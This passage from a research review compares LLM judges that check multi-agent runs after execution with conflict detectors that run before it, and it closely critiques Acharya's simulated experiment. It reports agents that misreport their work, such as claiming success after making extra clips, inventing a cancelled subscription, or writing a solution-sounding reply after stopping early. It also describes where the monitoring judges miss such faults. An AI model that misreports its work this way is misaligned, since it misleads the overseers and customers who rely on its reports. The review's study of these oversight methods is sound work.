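A judge works in a separate context and receives only what the pipeline passes to it. It therefore doesn't inherit the agent's assumptions, but it also lacks any information the agent gathered and didn't record. The judge and the agent can still use the same model. Aghzal and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5-nano for both their main agent and the judge.

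The verdict has no effect until another part of the system acts on it. In Aghzal and colleagues' system, a judge also checked each intermediate goal, and the agent made a new plan after repeated failures. *Fara-1.5* excludes rejected runs from the training data. A company might instead alert an employee or ask the agents to repair the damage.

### The case for a judge

A judge is attractive mainly because it needs no formal model of the process. Acharya's framework can compare a refund with a hold only if someone has defined the two as incompatible. A judge can read the company's policy in plain English and apply it to a combination of actions nobody anticipated.

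A judge can also inspect real results, which don't exist yet when a model reviews a proposed action. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that can examine the computer after the agent has finished. In one example, an agent had to record a single video but made three clips and reported success. Two other judges passed the run, but this one checked the stored files and found the extra clips. In another example, the other judges failed a run, but this one confirmed from the media player's database that the agent had queued the right items in the right order.

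Finally, a judge can compare what the result means with what the request asked for. This comparison is needed to find silent failures, in which the system finishes without reporting an error. Ordinary monitoring software would miss them because it looks for crashes and error messages. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that about 75% of failures were silent.

### Agreement with human reviewers

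Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts. Cemri and colleagues (2025) used this method to test the judge that sorts failures into the 14 modes of their MAST taxonomy. The judge matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites these figures as a benchmark for its own judge.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

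κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two MAST figures imply that the two sides would agree about 74% of the time by chance, probably because most failure modes are absent from most runs and both sides usually mark them as absent. A kappa of 0.77 is still good. The human annotators reached 0.88 among themselves after several rounds of refining their definitions.

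*Ask Your Advisor* applied the taxonomy to newer agents, some of which could consult a stronger model. People checked 40 failed runs and agreed with the judge's main label in 35 of them (87.5%). They agreed on all 10 runs by agents that worked alone, but on 7 of 10 by agents that had learned when to ask for advice. The judge labelled only failed runs, so this test measures how well it names a fault but not how often it would report a fault in a good run.

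Aghzal and colleagues checked their judge by labelling 50 intermediate goals and 50 whole tasks by hand. They agreed with its verdicts on 41 of the intermediate goals (82%) and 43 of the whole tasks (86%). Because the samples are small, the true agreement rate for intermediate goals could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. They don't report whether the judge's errors were missed failures or false alarms.

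Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected 931 runs of agents that operate Android phones, about half of them successful, and had two to four people label each run. They then tested six judging methods, each with five language models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences, so the best judges agreed with the final labels about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

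More evidence helped these judges. With GPT-5-mini, a simple judge was 83.8% accurate when it saw only the last screenshot and 90.8% accurate when it saw 48 screenshots from the whole run. Elaborate methods did no better than the simple judge. Wang and colleagues also found that one language model tended to reject good runs while another tended to accept bad ones, a difference that a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

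High agreement can even be mostly due to chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a formal test of whether the results of an agent's tool calls support its answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The judge approved 6.4% of the answers and the formal test approved 20.9%, and two unrelated tests with these approval rates would agree about 75% of the time. *AgentLTL* attributes the gap to a stricter judge. But strictness alone doesn't explain it, because the figures imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both tests, so most of the answers the judge approved had failed the formal one. The figures don't show which of the two was wrong when they disagreed.

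Human labels contain errors too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web-agent runs that annotators in an earlier project had labelled successful, and rejected 8 of them. In one, the agent was asked to find a product pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a phone screen. Judges also agreed less with people about whether an agent had worked properly than about whether it had reached the right outcome. This matters for conflicts because shipping a cancelled order can look like a good outcome to someone who sees only the shipment.

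### Missed faults and false alarms

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured missed faults and false alarms separately. The test used a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent has to identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility and then issue a refund or pass the case to a person. A fixed script produced correct runs, and a program inserted one fault at a time, so every run's label was known without human judgment. The set contained 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults, such as a refund without the eligibility check.

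| Checker | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads only the request and the reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| Smaller model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |
| Eight fixed rules, no language model | 67% | 0% |

The smaller model's 99% recall means little because it flagged nearly everything. The judge that read only the reply could not tell runs with four of the six types of fault from clean runs, because the reply was identical in both. For instance, a refund issued without an eligibility check produces the same message as a proper one. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often.

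Mohammadi therefore recommends comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from. The judge's real ability to detect a fault is the difference between how often it flags faulty runs and how often it flags clean ones. For the judge that read only the reply, this difference was 16 percentage points over all six faults, far below its recall of 61%. The simulated judge's 66% recall in the only direct comparison with a pre-execution check may overstate its ability for the same reason.

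If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of the reply-only judge's alarms would be real. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would make its precision 55% rather than 100%.

The step-checking judge also missed most cases in which the agent did everything else correctly but added an invented promise to its reply, such as a claim that it had cancelled a subscription. The judge caught only 9 of 50 such cases, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence about a voucher. In the cases it missed, it found the steps in order and approved the run. Taking a majority vote of three judgments tripled the running time without a measurable gain, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time.

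The 86% recall may not hold for faults that occur naturally. When a language model handled 60 support cases without inserted faults, the rule checker and a check of the outcome found problems in 13. A step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped and written a reply that sounded like a solution. Both judging models in these tests were small models from 2024. Current models may do considerably better, but no model can detect a fault from a reply that the fault hasn't changed.

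In a working business, the rest of the system can fail to use what a judge observes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People read the transcripts and compared their findings with those of the automatic quality gate. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another.

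In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 concerned the contents of the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the judge's rubric had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. None of the notes affected the gate's decisions, because its developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed tests. The zero recall therefore applies to the gate as a whole, and the judge's own recall was probably higher. Nobody checked how many of the 125 notes were correct, so the judge's precision is unknown.

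The problems in the transcripts resemble conflicts over shared state. One customer asked for the total price of a coffee, asked two questions about caffeine, and then confirmed "my order". To check whether the agent had confirmed the right order, a judge had to compare the last message with one from several turns earlier. Zhang, Wang and Lei found that the gate did worst on defects like this, where each message looks fine alone but the messages don't fit together.

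### Contradictions that disappear before the final report

A judge that reads only the final report of a multi-agent system depends on what the agents passed on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, traced contradictions through such a system to see where they disappeared. They used 11 tasks in which agents review a company's documents for a legal transaction and write a report on potential problems. They created 73 contradictions by changing figures in some of each task's documents but not in others. For example, two documents might give different amounts for a company's annual revenue.

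The researchers compared three ways of organising the work. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could choose whether to use workers. In the third, the lead had to leave all reading to workers, who each had their own share of the documents. The researchers ran every arrangement twice with three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) on similar budgets, which gave 438 chances to catch a contradiction in each arrangement.

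| Share of contradictions | One agent | Optional workers | Compulsory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both figures | n/a | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the contradiction | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Compulsory workers found the most contradictory pairs but reported the fewest contradictions. Most of the loss occurred when workers summarised their reading for the lead. A worker who has seen only one of two contradictory revenue figures may find it unremarkable and leave it out. When both figures reached the lead, the final report flagged 72.2% of the contradictions if one worker had supplied both figures, but only 17.1% if they came from different workers.

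With compulsory workers, at least one of the two figures was missing from the final report for about 84% of the contradictions. A judge that saw only the report could not have found those contradictions. A judge with every agent's full trace could have found both figures in 68.7% of cases, provided it noticed them among everything else. The study didn't test this. Its judge only graded the reports and already knew which contradictions the researchers had planted.

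Conflicting actions leave more evidence than these contradictions between facts in documents. If one worker issues a refund and another freezes the account, both may omit this from their reports, but the company's records still show it. A judge can therefore detect conflicts over shared state better by reading the records than by reading the agents' summaries.

A judge that reads the full trace can still make mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), language models labelled errors in complete debates between agents. They sometimes recognised broad categories of failure but struggled to identify which turn caused an error or whether a later turn had repaired it. *MAESTRO* notes that a judge may pass a failed run because the correct answer appears somewhere in the trace, even though the agents didn't use it.

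*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) tested an alternative to a single judge with the whole history. After a failure, each agent reviewed its own part and then voted privately on which component was at fault. The vote identified the faulty component more accurately than a single outside judge in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to agree on the same wrong component. However, the method assigns blame for known failures, and an agent that doesn't know about a conflict may have nothing to report.

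### Detection without correction

Correctly flagging an error is useful only if it leads to a better result. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured this with 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Each reviewer then read the same 100 solutions, without knowing the correct answers, and either accepted each one or rejected it with a written critique. The solver had one chance to revise each rejected solution.

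| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver's own model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The model that reviewed its own work had the highest recall, at 85%, but it also rejected 35% of its correct answers. Its precision was 69%, compared with 96% for gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family. gpt-oss-20b caught fewer errors but led to more repairs. The improvement from 52 to 64 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 58 and 64 could be.

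Self-review did little damage only because the solver mostly ignored it. The solver kept its original answer in 15 of the 18 cases where the reviewer had wrongly rejected it. In the other 3, it followed the criticism and switched to a wrong answer.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested two ways for models to revise their answers to mathematics and science questions. In one, three copies of a model read one another's answers and could revise their own over several rounds. In the other, a single model reviewed and revised its own answer. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

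Nilayam and colleagues count every changed answer as a "detection", whether or not a judge flagged an error first. An answer could also change just because the model calculated differently the second time. A high share of wrong revisions does not necessarily mean that revision lowered accuracy, since replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score unchanged. When GPT-4.1 debated problems from a competition for strong school students, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

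Nilayam and colleagues also state that fewer than 2% of the changes were made to right answers. This is hard to reconcile with their result for GPT-4.1, which reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions. About 43 of its 126 changes produced a right answer, but accuracy still fell by two percentage points, so the model must have changed a good number of right answers to wrong ones. The models in the study are also fairly old, and most of the tests used models or settings without extended reasoning.

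Reviewing answers to questions is only partly like judging actions on shared state. In both cases, a reviewer can miss an error or object to good work, and an agent has to decide whether to follow the criticism. But a judge of shared state can look up the stock or the status of an account, while a mathematics reviewer has only the written solution. A conflict may also have several acceptable solutions, while an olympiad problem has one correct answer. For example, if two agents have promised a total of 90 units when only 60 are available, reducing either allocation could solve the problem. Repairs to shared state may therefore succeed more often than these figures suggest.

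Mistakes do more harm when they change shared state, though. A wrong revision of a math answer changes only some text, and the original is still there. If a judge objects to a valid refund and an agent reverses it, the customer loses money they were entitled to, and other agents may already be working from the changed record.

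## What did the direct comparison of the two approaches find?

Acharya's simulation of 600 business workflows is the only direct comparison of a conflict detector that runs before execution with a judge that runs after it. Every workflow finished in a valid state with the detector, but only about a quarter did with the judge. The judge raised far fewer false alarms and found slightly more of the conflicts. Acharya concludes that the timing of a check matters more than its accuracy. The results don't support this conclusion, because no workflow failed with the detector even though it missed about a third of the conflicts.

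### The simulated workflows

Acharya built four scenarios, each with its own agents and typical conflicts:

| Scenario | Agents | Examples of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 5 | One agent approves a transaction while another puts it on hold; two agents change a balance at once |
| Customer support | 4 | One agent resolves a ticket while another escalates it |
| Supply chain | 6 | Agents allocate more stock than exists, or schedule a shipment of unavailable goods |
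| Software development | 4 | One agent deploys code that fails another agent's tests |

Each scenario has its own process model, the description of the business that the early detector's rules rely on.

The simulator ran each scenario 50 times in each of three configurations, which imitate the agent frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph. The configurations differ in their pattern of interaction, how confident the agents are and the number of interactions per workflow, which is 10 to 18 for AutoGen, 8 to 14 for CrewAI and 6 to 12 for LangGraph.

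Ordinary tasks made up 80% of the runs. The other 20% were adversarial tasks, which Acharya designed to produce as many conflicts as possible. They also contained traps for the detector, in which two agents appear to disagree because they use different words for the same state, such as "clear" and "approved".

The experiment had five arms, or versions to compare:

- In the ungoverned arm, nothing checked for conflicts.
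- In the schema-only arm, the agents' messages had to follow a fixed format.
- In the judge arm, a simulated judge evaluated the agents' outputs after execution.
- In the full-framework arm, the early detector compared the agents' declared intentions before each action, and a fixed set of rules settled any conflict it found.
- The last arm used the same framework without the process model.

### The results

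| Arm | Precision | Recall | F1 | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.2% |
| Schema only | 100.0% | 21.4% | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| Judge after execution | 93.2% | 66.3% | 77.5% | 25.1% |
| Early detector, no process model | 28.7% | 65.4% | 39.8% | 100.0% |
| Early detector, full framework | 27.9% | 65.2% | 39.0% | 100.0% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The completion rate is the share of workflows that reach a valid end state with no unresolved conflict. The conflict rate was 25.9% in every arm, which Acharya explains as roughly one conflict in every four interactions.

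The judge's F1 is almost twice the detector's, but its completion rate is only a quarter as high. Acharya infers that "detection accuracy and workflow reliability are not the same thing", and argues that the judge fails because it finds conflicts only after they have corrupted shared state. The early detector stops many harmless actions, but these can be retried, whereas a missed conflict ruins the workflow.

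The process model made no visible difference. Precision was slightly higher without it, at 28.7% compared with 27.9%, even though its list of synonyms should reduce false alarms and the adversarial runs contained synonym traps. Acharya still describes preventing false alarms as the model's main contribution and expects a benefit in real companies, where vocabulary varies more, but the experiment provides no evidence for that benefit.

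The full framework also performed nearly the same in all three configurations, with precision of 27.0% to 29.3%, recall of 64.7% to 65.8% and a completion rate of 100%. Acharya takes this as a sign that the method works with any framework. But the experiment never ran AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph themselves, so the result shows only that the detector's performance barely changes with the simulator's settings.

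### Where the judge's accuracy came from

Acharya acknowledges that the experiment used no language model and plans to repeat it with live agents. This limitation matters most for the judge arm, because the simulated judge read no outputs and applied no policy. It was in effect a random process that Acharya set to catch 66% of conflicts with 93% precision. The 66.3% and 93.2% in the results are these settings with a little random variation, so they don't show how well a real judge detects conflicts.

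Acharya attributes the two rates to a 2025 report by Augment Code, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The company's guide on the subject (Shah, 2025, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems*) recommends an independent judge, but the version dated 27 May 2026 contains neither rate. An earlier version may have included them, since Acharya submitted the paper on 13 March 2026.

As evidence for judges, Shah's guide reports that the consulting firm PwC raised a system's accuracy from 10% to 70% by adding validation loops, and that a system for repairing computer outages became 1.5 times as successful with specialised agents for detection, diagnosis and validation. Neither result measures how many conflicts a judge catches. Shah also wants judges to catch errors before they spread between agents, whereas the simulated judge ran only after execution.

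Published recall figures for judges vary too widely to show whether 66% is too high or too low. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 86% of the faults planted in customer-support runs. In one batch of conversations from the ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied, the built-in judge caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%. These tests covered many kinds of faults, so neither figure is a recall rate for conflicts between agents. The choice of rate still has a large effect on the outcome, as the next calculation shows.

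The 25.9% conflict rate also depends on the simulator's scenarios and its share of adversarial runs, though Acharya reads it as a sign of how severe the coordination problem is. The ungoverned arm performed worse than any system researchers have observed in practice. It completed one workflow in 600, or 0.2%, while the worst system in Cemri and colleagues' collection, whose failure rates Acharya cites, completed about 13% of its tasks.

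### Recall and completion

According to the definition of the completion rate, a single unresolved conflict is enough to make a workflow fail. If a check is the only protection, a workflow with several conflicts can therefore succeed only if the check catches all of them. Suppose a check has recall r, a workflow contains k conflicts, and each catch is independent of the others. The chance C that the workflow completes is then

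C = rᵏ

The judge's recall was 0.663. It would catch all the conflicts in 29% of workflows with three conflicts (0.663³ = 0.291) and in 19% of those with four (0.663⁴ = 0.193). Its actual completion rate of 25.1% lies between the two. Solving the equation for k gives

k = ln 0.251 / ln 0.663 ≈ 3.36

The judge's result is therefore what one would expect if each workflow contained about 3.4 conflicts and catching a conflict always kept it from causing a failure. The schema-only arm, with a recall of 0.214 and a completion rate of 0.008, gives a similar estimate of about 3.1 conflicts. That estimate is rough, since 0.8% of 600 workflows is only five, but two very different checks point to between three and four conflicts per workflow.

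The same rule makes a clear prediction for the early detector:

0.652^3.36 ≈ 0.24

The detector should have completed about 24% of workflows, slightly fewer than the judge, but it completed 100%. This prediction hardly depends on the exact number of conflicts per workflow, because the two recall rates are so close. If the number varied randomly between workflows, following a Poisson distribution, the judge's result would imply an average of 4.1 conflicts per workflow, and the prediction for the detector would still be 24%.

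Independence is a safe assumption for a judge that works by random draws, but less safe for a detector that follows rules. The detector might miss the same type of conflict every time, and its misses would then cluster in certain workflows. Even so, clustering can't produce a completion rate of 100%. If all workflows contain the same number of conflicts and the misses cluster as tightly as possible, the 34.8% of conflicts that the detector missed account for every conflict in 34.8% of the workflows, so at most 65.2% can complete.

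The judge's result is also hard to reconcile with Acharya's explanation. If a late catch could not save a workflow, the judge's completion rate would have been close to 0.2%, no better than with no check at all. Instead, the rate was what one would expect if its catches counted in full. The table below compares the reported results with two consistent sets of rules. The number of conflicts comes from the judge's result in the first row and from the schema-only arm in the second.

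| Rule | Schema only | Judge | Early detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every catch saves, every miss ruins | 0.6% | 25% | 24% |
| Only early catches save, every miss ruins | 0.8% | about 0% | 26% |
| Reported result | 0.8% | 25.1% | 100.0% |

If timing decides the outcome in a simulation, the results should look like the second row. The reported results match neither row, because the scoring credited the judge for late catches and did not penalize the detector for misses.

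The schema-only arm had perfect precision but completed fewer than 1% of workflows. A program that enforces a message format normally rejects a bad message on arrival, before the receiving agent acts on it. If the simulated version worked this way, it was an early check too, and timing can't explain why its misses ruined workflows while the early detector's misses did not.

The completion rate given by the formula also depends heavily on the recall rate that Acharya chose for the judge. With 3.36 conflicts per workflow, a recall of 22% would give a completion rate of 0.6%, and a recall of 86% would give 60%. For 95% of such workflows to complete, any check would need to catch 98.5% of the conflicts.

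These calculations are inferences from the published totals, and one of those totals fits them poorly. Workflows run with the full framework averaged about 9.1 interactions. If 25.9% of those produced a conflict, there were only about 2.4 conflicts per workflow, and the rule would predict completion rates of 38% for the judge and 36% for the detector. The judge's actual rate of 25.1% could then be lower because it acts only after execution. But the schema-only arm also completed fewer workflows than predicted (0.8% instead of 2.6%), so more than three conflicts per workflow would explain both results better.

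The simulator probably placed at least one conflict in almost every workflow, since only one ungoverned workflow succeeded. If it had scattered conflicts at random, with a 25.9% chance of conflict in each of 9.1 interactions, about 6.5% of workflows, or 39 out of 600, would have had no conflict and completed without any check.

The judge's completion rate of 25.1% doesn't match any whole number of workflows out of 600, since 150 would be 25.0% and 151 would be 25.2%. The figure may be an average of rounded results, or the judge arm may have had a different number of runs. Neither explanation would change the argument.

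### Possible explanations for the 100%

The 600 runs averaged 3.36 conflicts per workflow, or about 2,000 in total, and the detector missed about 700 of them. Something must have kept all 700 from being counted as unresolved.

False alarms may have accidentally prevented some of the conflicts the detector missed. Suppose the detector misses a conflict between agents A and B but raises a false alarm about A and a third agent. If the false alarm delays A's action, the conflict with B may never happen. There were many opportunities for this because, at its recall and precision, the detector raised about 7.9 alarms per workflow, of which 5.7 were false, and a workflow had only about nine interactions.

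If every alarm stops a different action, which is a generous assumption, 86% of all actions stop at least once. If every conflict also involves two actions, a missed conflict takes place only when neither action stops, which happens in about 2% of cases. About 14 of the 700 missed conflicts would then remain, and the completion rate would be about 98%. False alarms could therefore account for most of the gap. But this estimate also assumes that a stopped action doesn't cause the same conflict when the agent retries it. That is plausible when two agents compete for stock, because the second agent reads the updated figure, but less so when one agent is trying to approve a transaction and another is trying to put it on hold, because a delay doesn't change either agent's goal.

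If false alarms did produce the result, the detector's ability to recognise conflicts contributed little to it. The early detector's precision was 27.9%, while a detector that stopped interactions at random would have a precision equal to the conflict rate, 25.9%. If Acharya counted conflicts and alarms in the same units, the detector flagged 65% of the conflicting interactions and 59% of the safe ones, which is hardly better than chance. The units may differ, since Acharya counted real conflicts per business entity, such as an order or an account, to avoid counting the same conflict several times. Acharya could have tested whether detection mattered by adding an arm with the same number of alarms at random moments. If that arm had also completed every workflow, frequent stopping rather than detection would explain the result.

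The framework's drift monitor may also have contributed to the result. It estimates how far the agents' views of the situation have diverged and realigns them when the gap becomes too large. It recorded 1,349 such events in the 600 runs, a little over two per workflow, and some of these corrections may have removed conflicts that the detector had missed. The judge arm had no such monitor. Acharya set out to measure the monitor's effect but didn't run the framework without it, so its contribution remains unknown. Acharya links the high number of events in the supply chain and customer support scenarios to longer and more complex workflows, but customer support had the shortest workflows of the four scenarios, averaging 8.4 interactions.

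The simplest explanation is that the simulator scores every conflict as resolved whenever the framework is switched on, whether or not the detector flagged it. This would produce the published result of exactly 100% in every scenario and configuration, with and without the process model. A random process with a 98% success rate would have left about a dozen failures in each arm, so scoring is the more likely cause, though the published figures don't prove it.

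The simulation program could settle the matter because it contains the rule that marks a workflow as complete. Acharya names a public GitHub repository for the source code, process models, simulation program and full results. If the rule checks for unresolved real conflicts, the 100% needs another explanation, such as the false alarms. If it checks only whether the framework was active, or whether the framework dealt with the conflicts it had found, the 100% follows from the rule.

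The full results would also allow a test that doesn't depend on reading the code. If longer workflows have more conflicts, the judge should have done worse with AutoGen's 10 to 18 interactions than with LangGraph's 6 to 12. Assuming the number of conflicts is proportional to the midpoint of each range, the rule predicts a completion rate of about 18% for AutoGen and 33% for LangGraph. Acharya's paper breaks down completion rates this way only for the full framework, where every value is 100%.

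A fast rerun could also show how much the results depend on chance. All the runs start from one seed, the number that initialises a program's random choices. Other seeds would produce different workflows and judge errors, but they would probably change the judge's completion rate by only a few percentage points, far too little to close the 75-point gap.

Even with a correct scoring rule, false alarms would not lower the completion rate, because a stopped action can always be retried. A check that stopped every action once would have perfect recall and would still count as completing every workflow. The experiment therefore can't show whether the detector's recall justifies its many false alarms.

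### The comparison with databases

Acharya supports the conclusion with an analogy to databases. Conservative methods, such as two-phase locking, give up speed for correctness, while optimistic methods are faster but risk cascading failures. Acharya compares the early detector to locking and the post-hoc judge to optimistic concurrency control.

The second half is wrong, because optimistic methods also check before they commit. In Kung and Robinson's design, a transaction's changes stay private until it passes validation, so a failed transaction causes no cascade because no other transaction has used its results. Kung and Robinson require even read-only transactions to pass validation before the system returns an answer, because they treat the answer to a query as equivalent to a write.

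Locking and optimistic validation are therefore both pre-execution checks. A database that worked like the judge arm would publish every change immediately and look for errors later, which neither method does. Acharya uses the term "optimistic concurrency" for one of the framework's rules, which also takes effect before execution and gives priority to the agent that registered its intention first.

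The first half of the analogy also has a problem, because two-phase locking guarantees a correct outcome if every transaction follows its rules, but a detector that misses 35% of conflicts does not, however many harmless actions it stops. The detector slows execution as a conservative method does, without providing the correctness that justifies the lost speed in a database.

### An experiment that would isolate timing

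The experiment changed the detector and the timing together. The rule-based detector ran only before execution and the judge only after it, so half of the possible combinations are missing:

| | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detector | 100.0% | Not tested |
| Judge | Not tested | 25.1% |

The most important missing arm would run the same detector after execution. The detector would raise the same kinds of alarms with the same recall, so any difference in completion would come from the timing. An arm with a judge before execution would complete the design.

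*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking agents, classifies checks by timing as a separate dimension. It distinguishes checks of a complete plan before execution, checks of each action just before it runs, and post-hoc checks of the whole record. Acharya's detector belongs to the second group. Both the survey and Acharya's paper state that a post-hoc check can't prevent harm during execution, but this is true by definition and doesn't show how many workflows an early check would save.

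A fair test also requires the same response to an alarm whether it comes before or after execution. The framework has a fixed procedure for settling conflicts its early detector finds, but Acharya describes no comparable procedure for the judge. The test would need a way to repair the problems the judge finds, and it would need to run the drift monitor in all arms or none.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) compares two checkers, a language model and a fixed program, while keeping timing and evidence the same. It studies handoffs, in which one agent passes requirements to the next, and both checkers test whether the resulting decision meets those requirements. In one arm, the model's verdict counts. In another, the model runs alongside the program on identical inputs, so the researchers can compare the two on the same run. Isolating the effect of timing would require using one checker at two different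 moments.

In the same experiment, the fixed program has no access to the correct answers, and the scorer uses a second, independently written version of the rules. Tests confirm that the two versions agree on every possible input. An unreadable verdict from the model counts as no alarm, as it would in a working system. If Acharya's simulation separated scoring from detection in a similar way, a scorer would examine the final state of each workflow without knowing which arm it came from. A missed conflict would then count equally against the early detector and the judge.

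Checks before and after execution are also less distinct than they appear in the two-arm comparison. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent system that checks the screen before each important action. An action's precondition assumes that the previous action worked, so the check also serves as a check on the previous action and detects, one step later, a failure that produced no error message. No such check follows the last action in a run, so the system adds a judge at the end.

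A good experiment would therefore vary when conflicts are checked for: before the action, one step after it, five steps after it and at the end of the run. Acharya states only that the judge works after execution, which could mean any of the last three. The completion rate at each point would show how quickly catching a conflict becomes less useful as the delay grows. This would probably differ between scenarios, since an order for unavailable stock may still be correctable several steps later, while a payment that has left the account can't be recalled even one step later.

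## Why does a check after execution come too late for shared state?

If a check runs after the commit, other agents can use a wrong result before anyone knows that it is wrong. Acharya's simulation doesn't demonstrate this, but the argument doesn't depend on a simulation. It has four premises:

1. Once an action commits, other agents can see its effect.
2. Some of them read it and act on it.
3. The judge's verdict arrives later.
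4. The verdict doesn't change what the agents have already read or done.

If all four premises hold, a post-hoc judge can limit the damage from a conflict, but by definition it can't prevent the first corruption. How much further harm follows is an empirical question, and the premises hold better in some systems than in others.

### Twelve seconds with a wrong stock figure

In the unprotected warehouse, agent B overwrote agent A's figure of 10 with 20, so the record shows 20 units available even though the agents have promised 30 more units than exist.

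Suppose a judge starts as soon as B's write commits and needs four sequential language model calls to read both agents' traces and reach a verdict. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) puts the average call at two to three seconds, so the judge might take 12 seconds, while three other agents are working.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | B's write commits, and the judge starts |
| 2 s | A sales agent reads the figure 20 |
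| 3 s | A purchasing agent reads it |
| 5 s | A reporting agent reads it |
| 7 s | The sales agent e-mails a customer and promises 15 units |
| 9 s | The purchasing agent cancels an order to the supplier, because 20 units are above the minimum stock |
| 12 s | The judge correctly reports that the figure is wrong |
| 14 s | The reporting agent, unaware of the verdict, files a daily summary with the figure 20 |

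Some of these consequences are easier to reverse than others:

| Consequence | After a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The stock record | Reversible, though someone must decide whether A or B gives up units |
| The daily summary | Avoidable, if the system tells the reporting agent before it files |
| The cancelled order | Reversible until the supplier's deadline passes |
| The e-mail | Irreversible; a second e-mail can correct it, but the customer may already have relied on the first |

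The verdict is still useful, because a fourth agent that reads the record after the correction gets the right figure instead of the wrong one.

### Results held back until the judge approves

A system can keep other agents from seeing a result right away by first putting it in a staging area that they can't read. B would then write 20 to a private copy, and the other three agents would still read A's figure of 10 during the 12 seconds the judge takes. The judge examines finished work, but its check still comes before the commit and can stop the write from reaching shared state. Kung and Robinson's private copies work this way, and so does a pull request that waits for review. A system can also stage an e-mail by keeping it in an outbox.

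In *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the text that agents pass to each other. Their system, SeqCV, works through subtasks one at a time. Whenever an agent writes a short piece of text, SeqCV checks whether several different language models consistently support it. If they do, later subtasks can build on the text; otherwise, SeqCV discards it and divides the subtask into smaller ones.

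On reasoning and coordination tasks, SeqCV raised accuracy by up to 30% over existing agent systems. This best-case gain doesn't isolate the effect of an early check, because SeqCV also uses several models and runs its subtasks in sequence. Agreement between models also doesn't show that a stock figure is correct, because several models can find 20 units believable if none of them looks up the allocations.

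Staging can slow a pipeline down, because agents have to wait for results they need. Yao and colleagues report that SeqCV still gets more useful work done in a given time than parallel pipelines, which may correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, counts SeqCV among the systems that preserve consistency but give up the speed of parallel work. Both can be true, because a parallel pipeline is fast only if it spends little time on repairs.

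Lin and colleagues turn this into a rule. Parallel work saves time only if

sum of all subtask times > time of the slowest subtask + time to rediscover context + time to reconcile results

Three subtasks of four minutes each take 12 minutes in sequence. In parallel they take four minutes plus the two overheads, so parallel work is faster only if the overheads total less than eight minutes. SquidAgent reduces the overheads by giving each worker the coordinator's full context and by settling shared conventions before the workers start. It makes its estimates in output tokens because language models predict the length of their answers better than the time they will take. On nine tasks, it finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code on average.

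*Sherlock* instead avoids some of the waiting by starting later steps on a provisional result while a verifier, usually another language model, is still checking it. If the verifier leaves the result essentially unchanged, the system keeps the later steps' output. Otherwise, it discards that output and reruns the steps with the corrected result.

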